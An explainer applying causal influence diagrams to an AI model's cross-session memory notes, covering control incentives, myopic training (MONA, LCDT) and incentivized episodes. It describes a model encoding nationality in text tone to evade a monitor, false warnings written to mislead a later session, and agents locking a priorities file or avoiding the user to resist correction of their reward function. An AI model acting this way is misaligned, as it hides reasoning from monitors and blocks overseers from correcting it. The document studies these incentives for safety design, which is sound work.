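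### When a note is expensive

If session 1 encodes F in the note and session 2 decodes it correctly, the expected total is 1 − s/2. Without a note, the expected total is 0.5, so encoding is worthwhile only if s is below 1. When s = 1.2, encoding gives an expected total of 0.4, so session 1 always writes 0 under every optimal policy.

Whether the control incentive disappears along with the notes depends on how session 2 would respond to a 1. Session 2 never reads a 1 under an optimal policy, so its response to one doesn't affect the expected total. Its response to a 0 doesn't affect the total either, because a 0 carries no information and any answer is right half the time. Following, reversing and ignoring the note are therefore all optimal, as long as session 1 never writes a 1.

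The next table compares the total with what it would be if the store held the value from the other possible write. In each row, session 1 uses the rule that is best given session 2's rule. "Ignores" here means session 2 always runs the tests.

| s | Session 2's rule | F | Session 1 writes | Total | Total with the other value in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Follows | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
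| 0.2 | Follows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Ignores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Ignores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | Follows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | Follows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Ignores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Ignores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With s = 1.2, the incentive is present if session 2 follows the note and absent if session 2 ignores it. Both rules belong to optimal policies, so the incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal.

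In the row with s = 1.2, a session 2 that follows the note and F = 1, the total would rise from 0 to 1 if the store held the warning. The nested counterfactual changes what the store holds but leaves session 1's actual write as it was, so s is not subtracted. If session 1 wrote the warning itself, the total would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. In the row below, where F is 0, the lack of a warning in the store keeps session 2 from skipping reliable tests. A control incentive can therefore be present even when session 1 never writes a warning.

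The result is different for the impact incentive, measured here by how far M1 moves from the baseline policy "always write 0". With s = 1.2, the baseline is session 1's best rule whatever session 2 does, because r1 − r0 cannot exceed 1, so there is no impact incentive on M1 in any of the four senses. With s = 0.2, both optimal policies have session 1 write a 1 for one of the two values of F, and the impact incentive is A-optimal.

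A small change to the model can also make an incentive A-optimal when it was previously only E-optimal. Suppose that, in 1 percent of the cases where the tests are unreliable, the user adds a warning to the store. Session 2 now sometimes reads a 1, and a 1 always means that the tests are unreliable. In the only optimal policy, session 1 writes 0 every time and session 2 follows the note, for an expected total of 0.505. The control incentive on M1 is now A-optimal, even though session 1 behaves as before. So before relying on a finding that an incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal, a modeler should check whether anything besides the earlier session could put the unused note in the store.

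### What the graph can still rule out

Checking every policy is tedious even with two sessions, and in a real system it is usually impossible. Applying the single-decision graphical tests, with the other decisions treated as chance nodes, avoids some of that work. Carey proves that any incentive these tests rule out is absent in all four senses.

The proof relies on the fact that a graphical test rules out an incentive only if *no* functions for the chance nodes could produce it. Those functions include every rule that the other decisions might follow. So if the test rules out the incentive, no policy produces it, and the incentive doesn't exist in the E-pre-optimal sense. The chain of implications then rules it out in the other three senses.

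In the running example, this criterion rules out a control incentive for W1 on F, since no arrow leads from the write back to the tests' reliability. It also rules out one for A2 on M1, because session 2 reads the store too late to change it. It doesn't rule out a control incentive for W1 on M1, because the path W1 → M1 → A2 → U2 runs through session 2's decision.

If the test does not rule out an incentive, some model with that graph has it in the E-pre-optimal sense. This does not show that the incentive is possible in any of the three stronger senses. For example, a control incentive on the memory cannot be A-pre-optimal if the note only informs later sessions, because under one possible policy, every later session ignores what it reads.

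The incentive can be A-pre-optimal if the note changes the situation that later sessions face. Suppose the store holds a settings file that switches the payment tests off by itself, so that session 2 scores 1 whenever M1 equals F, whatever it decides. With s = 0.2, session 1 should write 1 when F is 1, because the total is then 0.8, compared with −0.2 if the store held the other value. These totals don't depend on session 2's rule, so the control incentive is A-pre-optimal.

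Carey cautions that in diagrams with more than one agent, an incentive might arise even though the single-agent test rules it out. If another agent can observe a policy and respond to it strategically, the two agents' policies may influence each other along routes that the graph doesn't show.

### Choosing a notion for a practical question

Carey suggests the optimal notions for studying the incentives of a fully trained model, and the pre-optimal ones for studying suboptimal policies as well. Within each pair, the choice depends on whether someone wants to show that an incentive is present or absent.

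Suppose an engineer expects training to find an optimal policy but can't tell which one. The engineer can predict that the write will have a control incentive on the memory only if that incentive is A-optimal. With s = 0.2, for example, the prediction holds whether the sessions settle on "1 means unreliable" or on the opposite code. To guarantee that the trained system will lack the incentive, the engineer must show that the incentive isn't E-optimal. Showing that it isn't A-optimal is not enough. With s = 1.2, for example, training might produce a session 2 that follows notes or one that ignores them.

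The optimal notions can mislead if training doesn't reach the best policy. With s = 0.2, suppose session 1 always writes 0 and session 2 always runs the tests. The expected total is 0.5, and neither session can raise it by changing its own rule alone. A training method that adjusts one rule at a time, and keeps only changes that raise the total, would leave both rules as they are. The control incentive on M1 is A-optimal in this model, but the system produced by this training doesn't have it.

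A pre-optimal notion is more suitable for a system that is still in training, or one whose later sessions may run on another developer's model. An A-pre-optimal incentive persists whichever model runs those sessions. This is useful if the designers want the incentive, but the condition is hard to meet for a memory that has an effect only if it is read. Designers who want to be sure that an incentive is absent should try to show that it isn't E-pre-optimal, and the graph alone may be enough for that. An E-pre-optimal incentive is little cause for alarm, since a single far-fetched rule for session 2 can be enough to produce it.

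Sometimes the engineer can measure how session 2 behaves, which makes all four notions unnecessary. Suppose repeated runs show that the billing assistant skips the tests 70 percent of the time with the warning in its context and 10 percent of the time without it. Using these rates as session 2's decision rule gives r1 − r0 = 0.6. The write then has a control incentive on the memory, and when the tests are unreliable, leaving the warning raises the expected total as long as the penalty for leaving it is less than 0.6.

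## Choosing whether a write answers for one session's score or for later ones too

In the calculations so far, session 1 had a reason to warn session 2 because its objective was the total U1 + U2. Suppose the developer instead trains the assistant on each session's score alone. Session 1 then loses 0.2 by leaving a warning and gains nothing when session 2 makes the right choice. There is no longer a control incentive on the memory, even though the sessions, the notes and the store are the same as before.

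The write now has a *session-only utility* instead of a spanning one, so the agent chooses it only for the score of the session in which it writes. A modeler has to decide which utility applies before testing for any incentive.

### Two utility nodes still make one sum

In a single-agent diagram, the agent maximizes the sum of U1 and U2, so drawing U1 beside session 1 and U2 beside session 2 does not make each session work for its own score. Merging the two into one node would leave every optimal policy unchanged. The modeler can check this by solving the example and seeing whether session 1 gives up 0.2 so that session 2 can gain 1. If it does, the utility is spanning, even if the modeler intended otherwise.

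There are two correct ways to draw a session-only utility. The first uses a separate diagram for each decision. In the diagram for W1, U1 is the only utility node, and A2 and U2 are chance nodes. In the diagram for A2, U2 is the utility node. Turning U2 into a chance node in a single shared diagram is not enough, because A2 would then affect no utility and every rule for session 2 would be optimal. The second keeps one diagram but divides it between two agents, one with W1 and U1 and the other with A2 and U2. Both drawings give the same result here because nothing done in session 2 can affect U1.

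| | Session-only utility | Spanning utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best write | Always 0 | 1 for one value of F, 0 for the other |
| Expected U1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Expected U2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected total | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Control incentive on M1 | Absent | Present |

The incentive is absent from the first column under any choice of functions, because M1 has no directed path to U1.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the same contrast to argue for a method of training AI systems that rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of how useful the step looks for the future. They compare its diagram with that of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses each action for all later rewards too. They conclude that ordinary training gives the agent control incentives on all later states and rewards, while their method gives it none beyond the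 present step. The graph firmly supports the claim about their method, but for ordinary training it shows only that such incentives are possible.

An impact incentive on M1 can remain under a session-only utility, because the write affects both M1 and U1. Suppose the assistant used to leave a warning whenever the tests were unreliable, and the developer then trains it on session scores alone. With the old behavior as the baseline, every optimal policy changes M1 from 1 to 0 whenever F is 1. If session 2 keeps following the notes, session 2's expected score falls from 1 to 0.5. Training removed the warnings because writing them lowered session 1's score, even though nobody rewarded the assistant for misleading session 2.

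If writing a note didn't lower session 1's score, the session would score the same whatever it wrote. It might then keep leaving accurate warnings out of habit, and the diagram would give no reason to expect otherwise. So an accurate note doesn't prove that session 1 has a utility spanning later sessions.

### Counting later scores in part

Session 1 could also give session 2's score a weight g between 0 and 1, for a utility of U1 + gU2. A weight of 0 counts only session 1's score, and a weight of 1 counts both scores in full. If session 2 follows the note, a warning about unreliable tests adds g to this utility and subtracts 0.2, so session 1 should write the warning only if g is greater than 0.2. If the warning makes session 2 only 60 percentage points more likely to skip the tests, as in the measured rates above, g has to be greater than 0.2/0.6, or one third.

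Dividing the utility by the weight g doesn't change which policies are best, and it turns the writing penalty into 0.2/g. A weight of one sixth therefore gives the same best policies as the earlier case with a penalty of 1.2, where the control incentive on M1 is E-optimal but not A-optimal. The graph is the same for every weight above zero.

A training setting that looks unrelated to sessions may implicitly set the weight g on session 2's score. Reinforcement learning often multiplies rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. Suppose training treats both sessions as one sequence and 200 steps separate the note from session 2's score. A factor of 0.99 per step gives g = 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, which is too low to justify the warning. A factor of 0.999 gives about 0.82, which is high enough.

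A developer who wants a firm limit can use a cutoff instead. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of their method that counts rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. They note that the ignored rewards can still affect behavior indirectly. For example, if each session answers for its own score and the next one's, session 1 has to plan for what session 2 will do, and session 2 acts partly to raise session 3's score. Session 3's score therefore affects session 1's plan, although it doesn't count for session 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect the resulting behavior to be hard to predict but probably more benign than optimizing for the whole future.

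### One score for a whole project

Suppose the company scores the assistant once, when the billing software ships. The diagram then has a single utility node, but the utility is spanning if the assistant chooses both the write and session 2's action to improve that score. We therefore can't tell from the number of utility nodes how far ahead the assistant looks when it chooses a write.

A project score may also not be a sum of separate session scores. Suppose the project scores 1 only if session 1's repair works and session 2 makes the right choice about the tests, and that leaving a warning still lowers the score by 0.2. If session 1 knows that its repair has failed, it has no reason to leave a warning, because nothing in the store can change the outcome. If it thinks the repair has an even chance of working, a warning about unreliable tests raises the expected score by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3,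 provided that session 2 follows it. In this model, the value of informing session 2 depends on how well session 1 did its own job, and a sum of separate session scores can't represent that dependence.

A modeler who adds a project node should also check that it doesn't repeat U2. Otherwise session 2's success counts twice, and a note can seem worth writing even when the utility lost by writing it is nearly double what the note's benefit justifies.

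### Ratings that arrive late

A score assigned to session 1 can still depend on session 2. Suppose the user rates session 1 a week later and gives it 0.5 if session 2 made the right choice. The rating is a chance node R with arrows from F and A2 and an arrow to U1, which creates the path W1 → M1 → A2 → R → U1. Session 1's utility is now its writing cost plus half of session 2's score, the same as with a weight of g = 0.5. The assistant's utility is therefore spanning, even if the developer believes that the assistant answers for one session at a time.

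The modeler can often tell whether session 2's choices could affect U1 by asking when that score becomes final. If U1 is final before session 2 begins, no arrow can run from those choices to U1. If it is still open, the modeler has to find out what could change it. For example, a support team might lower a session's score if the customer reopens the ticket within thirty days, and a note could affect whether that happens.

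The same problem can arise without any delay if the rater tries out the later step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that handled loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The first step resembles writing a note for a session that remembers nothing else. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

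Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the monitor missed it. When each step was trained only on its own reward, the loan decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then stopped scoring the first step by approval and instead used the result of a trial run, in which a frozen model read the text and made the loan decision. The hidden hints returned. The frozen model could not learn a code, but the rewriter could learn how that model already reacted to different wordings.

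In a diagram of the trial run, the frozen model's decision is a chance node on the path from the text to the score. Any control incentive is therefore on that decision, not on the real decision at the second step. But text that steers the frozen model will also steer the model used in the real second step if the two react alike.

### A rater who reads the note

Now suppose the rater ignores session 2 and looks at the store as soon as session 1 ends. The rater knows whether the tests are reliable and adds 0.5 to session 1's score if M1 matches F. Nothing that happens later affects that score.

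If F is 1, writing 1 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and writing 0 scores 0. If F is 0, writing 0 scores 0.5 and writing 1 scores −0.2. Session 1 therefore writes an accurate note every time, for an expected score of 0.4. The rater's scores also determine what a 1 means, which the spanning utility did not.

There is a control incentive on M1. When F is 1, session 1 scores 0.3. If session 1 still wrote the warning but the store held what it would have held had session 1 written 0, the rater would award nothing and the score would be −0.2. There is no control incentive on A2, because session 2's choice has no path to U1. Session 2 could follow the note, reverse it or ignore it without changing session 1's score. If it follows the note, its choices differ from what they would have been had session 1 always written 0, so there is an impact incentive on A2 relative to that baseline.

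The question "Does the assistant have an incentive to control its memory?" is therefore too vague, because it could refer to the note in the store, the text that reaches the next session's context (C2), or what the next session does. The table separates these, assuming that the rater gives 0.5 for a match with F and that session 2 loads the whole store and follows the note.

| What the rater compares with F | Control incentive on M1 | Control incentive on C2 | Control incentive on A2 |
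|---|---|---|---|
| The note as session 1 submits it (W1) | No | No | No |
| The contents of the store (M1) | Yes | No | No |
| The text that session 2 loads (C2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Session 2's choice (A2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Session 1 writes the same notes in all four cases, so an engineer cannot tell from the notes alone which row applies. Changing part of the system and retraining the assistant could reveal it. Suppose the warning again ends up on line 230 of the index, too far down to load. Moving it up would benefit an assistant whose rater looks at the loaded text, but not one whose rater reads the store. If session 2 began doing the opposite of what it read, the last row would be the only one in which session 1 had a reason to reverse its notes.

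These results assume that the rater knows the truth. A less informed rater might give any warning 0.5, believing that careful assistants leave warnings. Session 1 would then write 1 every time, for a net 0.3, and session 2 would learn nothing from the note. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

### Ratings based on predictions

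Many raters will try to predict how useful a note will be. If the rater submits the score before session 2 starts, there is no arrow from A2 to the rating, and so no control incentive on A2. But a rater who knows how session 2 reacts to notes can give the same scores as one who waits to see. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes the extreme case, in which a perfect predictor could produce the same training updates as the real outcomes would. The assistant would then learn to fit its notes to session 2's behavior just as closely as under a delayed rating. The predicted and delayed ratings would differ only if session 2 changed in a way the rater had not foreseen, since only the delayed ratings would reflect that change.

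Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Near the safer end, an overseer predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what follows. At the other end, the overseer waits for the final result and rewards the step for it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Better predictions are not always safer. They suggest that in the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hints, correctly expect a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve a trick it had not understood. For a memory system, the lack of a path through A2 is therefore most reassuring when the rater understands its own reasons for approving a note.

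### The episode that training rewards

Developers often call a natural unit of work, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, an "episode". Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode* and distinguishes it from the *incentivized episode*, the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to June, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because later consequences can't affect the updates. It may be much shorter, but a developer can't shorten it just by calling a smaller unit of work an "episode".

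A session is an intuitive episode, but it may not be the incentivized episode. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that can each day either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. If training teaches the agent to give, then a day is not the incentivized episode, even if the developer calls each day an episode. An agent faces the same kind of choice when leaving a note would lower its score in session 1. If training favors notes for their effect on session 2, then U2 belongs in the write's utility.

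The reward formula may not determine whether a write is chosen for one session's score or for later ones too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several learning methods on a similar choice. Cooperating lowered a learner's reward by 0.5 at the current step and raised it by 1 at the next. All the learners used a discount factor of 0, which should have made them optimize only the current step's reward. Plain learners almost never cooperated, but in three of five runs, a Q-learning program cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

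The program had learned from a misleading average. If each choice had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have brought an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the program mostly repeated its previous choice, so defecting usually brought −0.5 and cooperating usually brought 0. Cooperation looked better because it tended to occur when earlier cooperation was raising the reward. An assistant that uses one rule in every session could get credit for its notes in the same way, since it writes good notes in the same sessions in which it has good notes to read.

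Selection among several trained systems can have a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues also trained groups of learners and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Large groups often learned to cooperate, although each learner's training still gave no weight to future rewards. A company might train several versions of an assistant on session scores and then keep the version whose users finish the most projects. That choice favors versions that write useful notes, even if no session's score rewards those notes. Carlsmith expects that in many cases such outer rounds of selection will exert much weaker pressure than the main training, so a small weight on U2 may describe them better than a weight of 1.

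In these simple tests, Krueger and colleagues largely removed the cooperation by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited a different learner. The equivalent for an assistant would be to train it in each session with a memory store that a different assistant had filled. This remedy may not work, since it did little in their simulation of a news recommender.

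Even if the incentivized episode is one session, the trained model may care about later ones. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes and ends up wanting as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward within the ten minutes. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly warns that short-sighted training is not sufficient for short-sighted thinking. A diagram with a session-only utility therefore shows that the session's score gives the assistant no reason to steer its successors through the store, but it cannot rule out that the model has such a goal of its own.

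## Treating later sessions as the same agent, another agent or a fixed environment

With a session-only utility, session 1 has no reason to pay for a warning, however session 2 behaves. With a spanning utility, the value of the warning depends on what session 2 does with it, so the modeler has to decide how to represent session 2's choice. There are three options:

- Under the *same-agent reading*, one agent chooses the rules for W1 and A2 together, to maximize a single utility.
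- Under the *separate-agent reading*, A2 belongs to another agent, which has its own utility and chooses its rule in response to session 1's.
- Under the *fixed-environment reading*, A2 is a chance node. Session 2 may still react to the note, but the way it reacts is given and does not adapt.

How to model session 2 is a separate choice from what utility to give session 1. People often confuse the two because calling session 2 "another agent" seems to imply that session 1 doesn't care how session 2 does. But an agent can care about another agent's results, just as a nurse going off shift can care a great deal whether the notes help the next nurse. The comparison below therefore keeps session 1's utility at U1 + U2, except in the cases that explicitly change it.

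### What the graph shows under each reading

The graphical test gives the same result for all three readings. A control incentive for W1 on M1 is possible because the path W1 → M1 → A2 → U2 ends at a utility node that counts for session 1. The test does not depend on whether A2 is a decision or a chance node, or on whose decision it is. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, applied the test to each action in a separate diagram.

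The choice of treatment affects whether the possible incentive is actually present and how strong it is. One measure of strength is how much session 1's expected utility would change if the store held the value from the other possible write, while the utility it loses by writing still depended on the write it actually made. In the running example, this change equals the difference between the probabilities that session 2 skips the tests after reading a 1 and after reading a 0.

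The reading also affects what reasons session 1 could have to influence the store. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), if a variable affects utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. Under the same-agent reading, M1 is such a variable, so session 1's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about F. Under the other two readings, session 1 doesn't choose the rule at A2, and it may have a reason to mislead session 2.

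### One agent choosing both rules

Under the same-agent reading, we compare every pair of rules and keep the best, as in the earlier table of totals. With s = 0.2, the best total was 0.9, reached with either of two codes, and there was an A-optimal control incentive on M1.

The same-agent reading assumes that something coordinates the two rules, such as a training process that rewards both sessions for the total. The wording of the prompts does not determine whether this assumption holds. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues told the model at the first step that "a future decision maker" would see only its summary, and at the second step they introduced that summary as "someone's analysis". Both phrases suggest two agents. But the same-agent reading describes the training better than the prompts do, because ordinary training adjusted both steps to earn the reward for the final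 decision, which is how the hidden hints arose.

### Separate agents with a common utility

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the *multi-agent influence diagram*, which assigns each decision node and each utility node to one of several agents. Each agent maximizes the expected sum of its own utility nodes. A policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give the agent higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others. For the two sessions to have a common utility, each agent needs its own copy of both U1 and U2.

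Turning a variable into another agent's decision can greatly increase the number of solutions. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example in which one side tries to deter an adversary from an aggressive operation. Once the adversary's response becomes a decision, the game has eight Nash equilibria. In one, the deterring side sends an explicit message if its capabilities are strong and a vague one otherwise.

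To find the equilibria of the running example, we need each session's best responses. With s = 0.2, they are as follows:

- If a 1 makes session 2 more likely to skip the tests by over 20 percentage points, session 1 should write 1 only when F = 1.
- If a 1 makes session 2 *less* likely to skip them by over 20 points, session 1 should write 1 only when F = 0.
- If the gap is smaller than 20 points in either direction, session 1 should always write 0.
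- If session 1 uses one of the two codes, session 2 should decode it.
- If session 1 always writes 0, every rule is a best response for session 2, because a 0 tells it nothing and it never sees a 1.

Two of the three kinds of equilibrium correspond to the familiar codes, each with an expected total of 0.9. In the third, session 1 never leaves a warning and session 2 ignores or nearly ignores the store, for an expected total of 0.5. Both agents would prefer either code, but neither can switch to one by changing its own rule alone, because the store is useful only if session 1 writes to it and session 2 reads it.

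Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, note that earlier definitions of incentives covered only one agent making one decision. They suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in *any* rational outcome of a game. Here we can take session 2's rule from an equilibrium, hold it fixed and apply the single-decision definition to W1. Session 1 then has a control incentive on M1 in both code equilibria, but not if session 2 ignores the store. So an incentive that is certain under the same-agent reading depends on the equilibrium under the separate-agent reading, although session 1's utility is the same in both.

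### Why the no-communication equilibrium is hard to rule out

One decision *strategically relies* on another if changing the rule at the second can make an optimal rule at the first suboptimal. Koller and Milch defined the concept for games, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies it to a single agent with several decisions. W1 and A2 rely on each other, because the best rule at W1 depends on how session 2 will interpret a 1, and the best rule at A2 depends on what session 1 means by a 1. If the reliance ran only one way, we could solve one decision first and then the other, but here we have to solve them together.

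Game theorists have stricter versions of Nash equilibrium that exclude unreasonable solutions. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) defines two of them for these diagrams. *Subgame perfectness* requires an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately. Here each session's best rule depends on the other's, so no smaller part can be solved separately, and the no-communication equilibrium passes. *Trembling hand perfectness* requires each rule to remain a best response when the other agents occasionally make small mistakes. The no-communication equilibrium can pass this test too. If session 1 sometimes writes a 1 by accident, equally often for both values of F, the accidental 1s carry no information about F, and session 2 gains nothing by responding to them.

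Accidental notes would have a different effect if they were informative. Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that the user adds a warning in 1 percent of the cases where the tests are unreliable. Session 2 should then follow the note even if session 1 never writes one, so session 1 gains by leaving warnings of its own. This removes the no-communication equilibrium, but both codes remain equilibria. A developer who wants sessions to use their memory could therefore put some accurate notes in the store at the start. In practice, session 2 might learn to use them only if they appeared in far more than one case in a hundred during training.

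An unsuccessful experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that separate learners can struggle to coordinate. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it would pay. Each was guaranteed the higher limit in half the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at very low prices. During training they tried several ways to share their limits, including a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high limit and 0.01 a low one. Their rewards rose when they cooperated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which used longer episodes than their other experiments and updated two agents at once. The result therefore shows only that agents can discover a profitable code and still fail to settle on it.

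Treating each session as a separate agent can help guarantee a Nash equilibrium when the assistant also faces an outside party with opposing interests. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) shows that a game with forgetful agents may have no Nash equilibrium if each decision must be randomized independently. An assistant modeled as one agent across many sessions may be forgetful in this way. Hammond and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an equilibrium when each session is a separate agent that remembers everything within that session.

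### A reader that does not adapt

If session 2 runs on a frozen model, the modeler can measure its decision rule and use it to turn A2 into a chance node. Let session 2 copy the note with probability q and otherwise flip a fair coin. It then skips the tests with probability (1 + q)/2 after reading a 1 and (1 − q)/2 after reading a 0, a difference of q. Let session 1 give session 2's score a weight of g, as in the partial weighting above.

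The earlier conditions on the gap and the weight combine into one. When F = 1, writing a 1 adds gq to session 1's expected utility and subtracts s, so session 1 leaves a warning only if gq > s. For example, with g = 0.5, q = 0.6 and s = 0.2, gq is 0.3 and session 1 leaves the warning. The control incentive on M1, by contrast, exists for any positive gq.

A fixed reader's behavior also determines which code session 1 has to use. If the reader tends to skip the tests after reading a 1, session 1 has to use 1 to mean "unreliable". But a fixed reader won't become more attentive, however long session 1 keeps writing accurate notes. A separate agent that knew the code would raise q to 1.

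The table compares the readings for s = 0.2 and g = 1. The last column gives the gap, which measures the strength of the incentive.

| Reading | What session 1 writes | Expected total | Strength of the control incentive on M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 1 for one value of F, 0 for the other | 0.9 | 1 |
| Separate agents, common utility, either code | 1 for one value of F, 0 for the other | 0.9 | 1 |
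| Separate agents, common utility, session 2 ignores the store | Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed reader, q = 0.6 | 1 only if F = 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fixed reader, q = 0.1 | Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixed reader, q = 0 | Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate agents, each with its own score | Always 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, session 1's utility is U1 alone, which rules out the incentive. Separating the sessions into two agents would not rule it out by itself. If session 1 kept the utility U1 + U2 and only session 2's utility were changed, to U2 alone, the equilibria would be the same as with a common utility, because session 2's actions don't affect U1.

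The best way to model later sessions of the same assistant can depend on the question. While session 1 is running, the model for session 2 may already be final, so treating session 2 as a fixed environment is a good way to estimate what a particular note will do. To predict the result of months of training, the modeler has to let both sessions' decision rules change. Treating the sessions as the same agent is then suitable if training improves both rules together for one total score. If two developers train the sessions for different scores, treating them as separate agents is more suitable.

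### When a false warning pays

The three readings differ more sharply when session 1 has a reason to mislead. Suppose session 1's utility includes an extra 1.5 whenever session 2 skips the tests, because skipping saves time. Skipping then gives session 1 a utility of 1.5 even when the tests are reliable, which is more than the 1 it gets when session 2 correctly runs them.

Under the same-agent reading, the agent adopts the rule "always skip" for session 2 and leaves the store unchanged, which gives an expected utility of 2. It doesn't need a false warning because it can choose the later action directly.

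If the later session is modeled as a fixed reader that always follows the note, session 1 leaves a warning every time. Even when the tests are reliable, a false warning gives session 1 a utility of 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, while an honest note of 0 gives it 1.

If session 2 is a separate agent that cares only about making the right choice, it learns nothing about F from the note in any equilibrium, because session 1 would benefit from writing any note that reliably led session 2 to skip the tests, whatever session 1 had found out. Session 2 may still skip the tests after a warning, but only because it has no better information.

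The hiring game that Hammond and colleagues use as an example has a similar problem. A worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to get a degree. A firm's automated system observes only whether the worker has a degree. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and getting the degree subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. If only hard-working people got degrees and the firm hired only graduates, a lazy worker would gain 3 by getting a degree and being hired. So the degree can't separate the two types of worker in equilibrium.

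### Agents whose later goals may change

An agent's design can also build in one of these readings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study agents whose reward function may change while they operate, either because the user corrects it or because the agent tampers with it. One proposed remedy for tampering has the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so it gains nothing directly from installing one that gives higher rewards. But its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then, so it may undo its own work. In the paper's example of this *time-inconsistent* behavior, an agent pushes rocks into a goal area and later removes them to make room for diamonds.

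The paper describes two ways for an agent to plan in this situation. An agent of the first kind takes the change in its reward function into account. Its diagram has a separate agent for each time step, and a path runs from the present action through the next reward function and the next action to the rewards given by the present reward function. Under certain assumptions, this agent can have a reason to influence its future reward function only in order to preserve it. The second kind ignores the change and plans as if it will choose all later actions itself, for its present reward function, without ever observing the new one. Its diagram has a single agent and no path through the future reward function to the rewards given by the present one.

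In the paper's grid world, the designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function favors rocks. A visit to the user corrects it. The paper works out how the best agent of each type would behave:

- An ordinary reward-maximizer changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that takes the change into account avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that ignores the change does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

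The billing assistant would face a similar choice if its store held a file of priorities. Suppose session 2 will be able to see whether the tests are reliable, but the user is about to edit the file so that session 2 always skips them to save time. Session 1 gets a utility of 1 if session 2 chooses correctly and 0 otherwise, and it can lock the file at a loss of 0.2. If session 1 takes the edit into account, locking the file is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and leaving it alone is worth 0.5, so it locks the user out. If it ignores the edit, it expects session 2 to choose correctly either way, so leaving the file alone seems to be worth 1 and session 1 does nothing.

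Merging the sessions into one agent would remove the path through the priorities file only with the further assumption that session 2 won't observe the new priorities. An assistant that made the same assumption about everything in its store would see no point in leaving notes that only inform later sessions, so the assumption would have to cover the priorities but not the ordinary notes. Even then, the paper's result requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the company's deployment software also read the priorities file, session 1 could have another reason to change it.

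*vulnerabilities in cdt and ti unaware agents* objects that agents of the second kind are very easy to exploit. Anyone could offer one a tiny reward for letting them change its values, and it would accept because it would see a free gain. In the example above, session 1 would accept 0.01 to let a stranger rewrite the priorities file, although it would lose 0.5 from the rewrite by its present standard. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

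A developer may make this choice without noticing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally account for the change, while Q-learning ignores it. SARSA resembles Q-learning but bases its estimates on the next action the program actually takes rather than the one with the highest current estimate.

### Assuming no influence over other decisions

LCDT, short for "lonely causal decision theory", goes further. Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi proposed it in 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* as a way to prevent AI systems from deceiving people. Ordinary causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected consequences according to a causal model. An LCDT agent does the same, but first alters the model:

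1. It finds every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones.
2. It cuts the last arrow on each path, the one that enters the other decision.
3. It fills the gap with a fixed prior over its own present choice, so that it still has a prediction of what the other decision-maker will do.

In the running example, LCDT cuts M1 → A2. Session 1 then chooses as if nothing it writes can affect whether session 2 skips the tests, so it always writes 0 to avoid the cost. It does so even if the prior has session 1 leaving accurate warnings and session 2 acting on them. The expected total is 0.5 instead of 0.9, despite the spanning utility. A commenter on the post, who works with causal influence diagrams, observed that the cut removes a control incentive on the later action.

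LCDT differs from the fixed-environment model, in which the reader follows an unchanging rule but its choice can still depend on the note. An LCDT agent treats the reader's choice as independent of the note, which amounts to assuming that q = 0.

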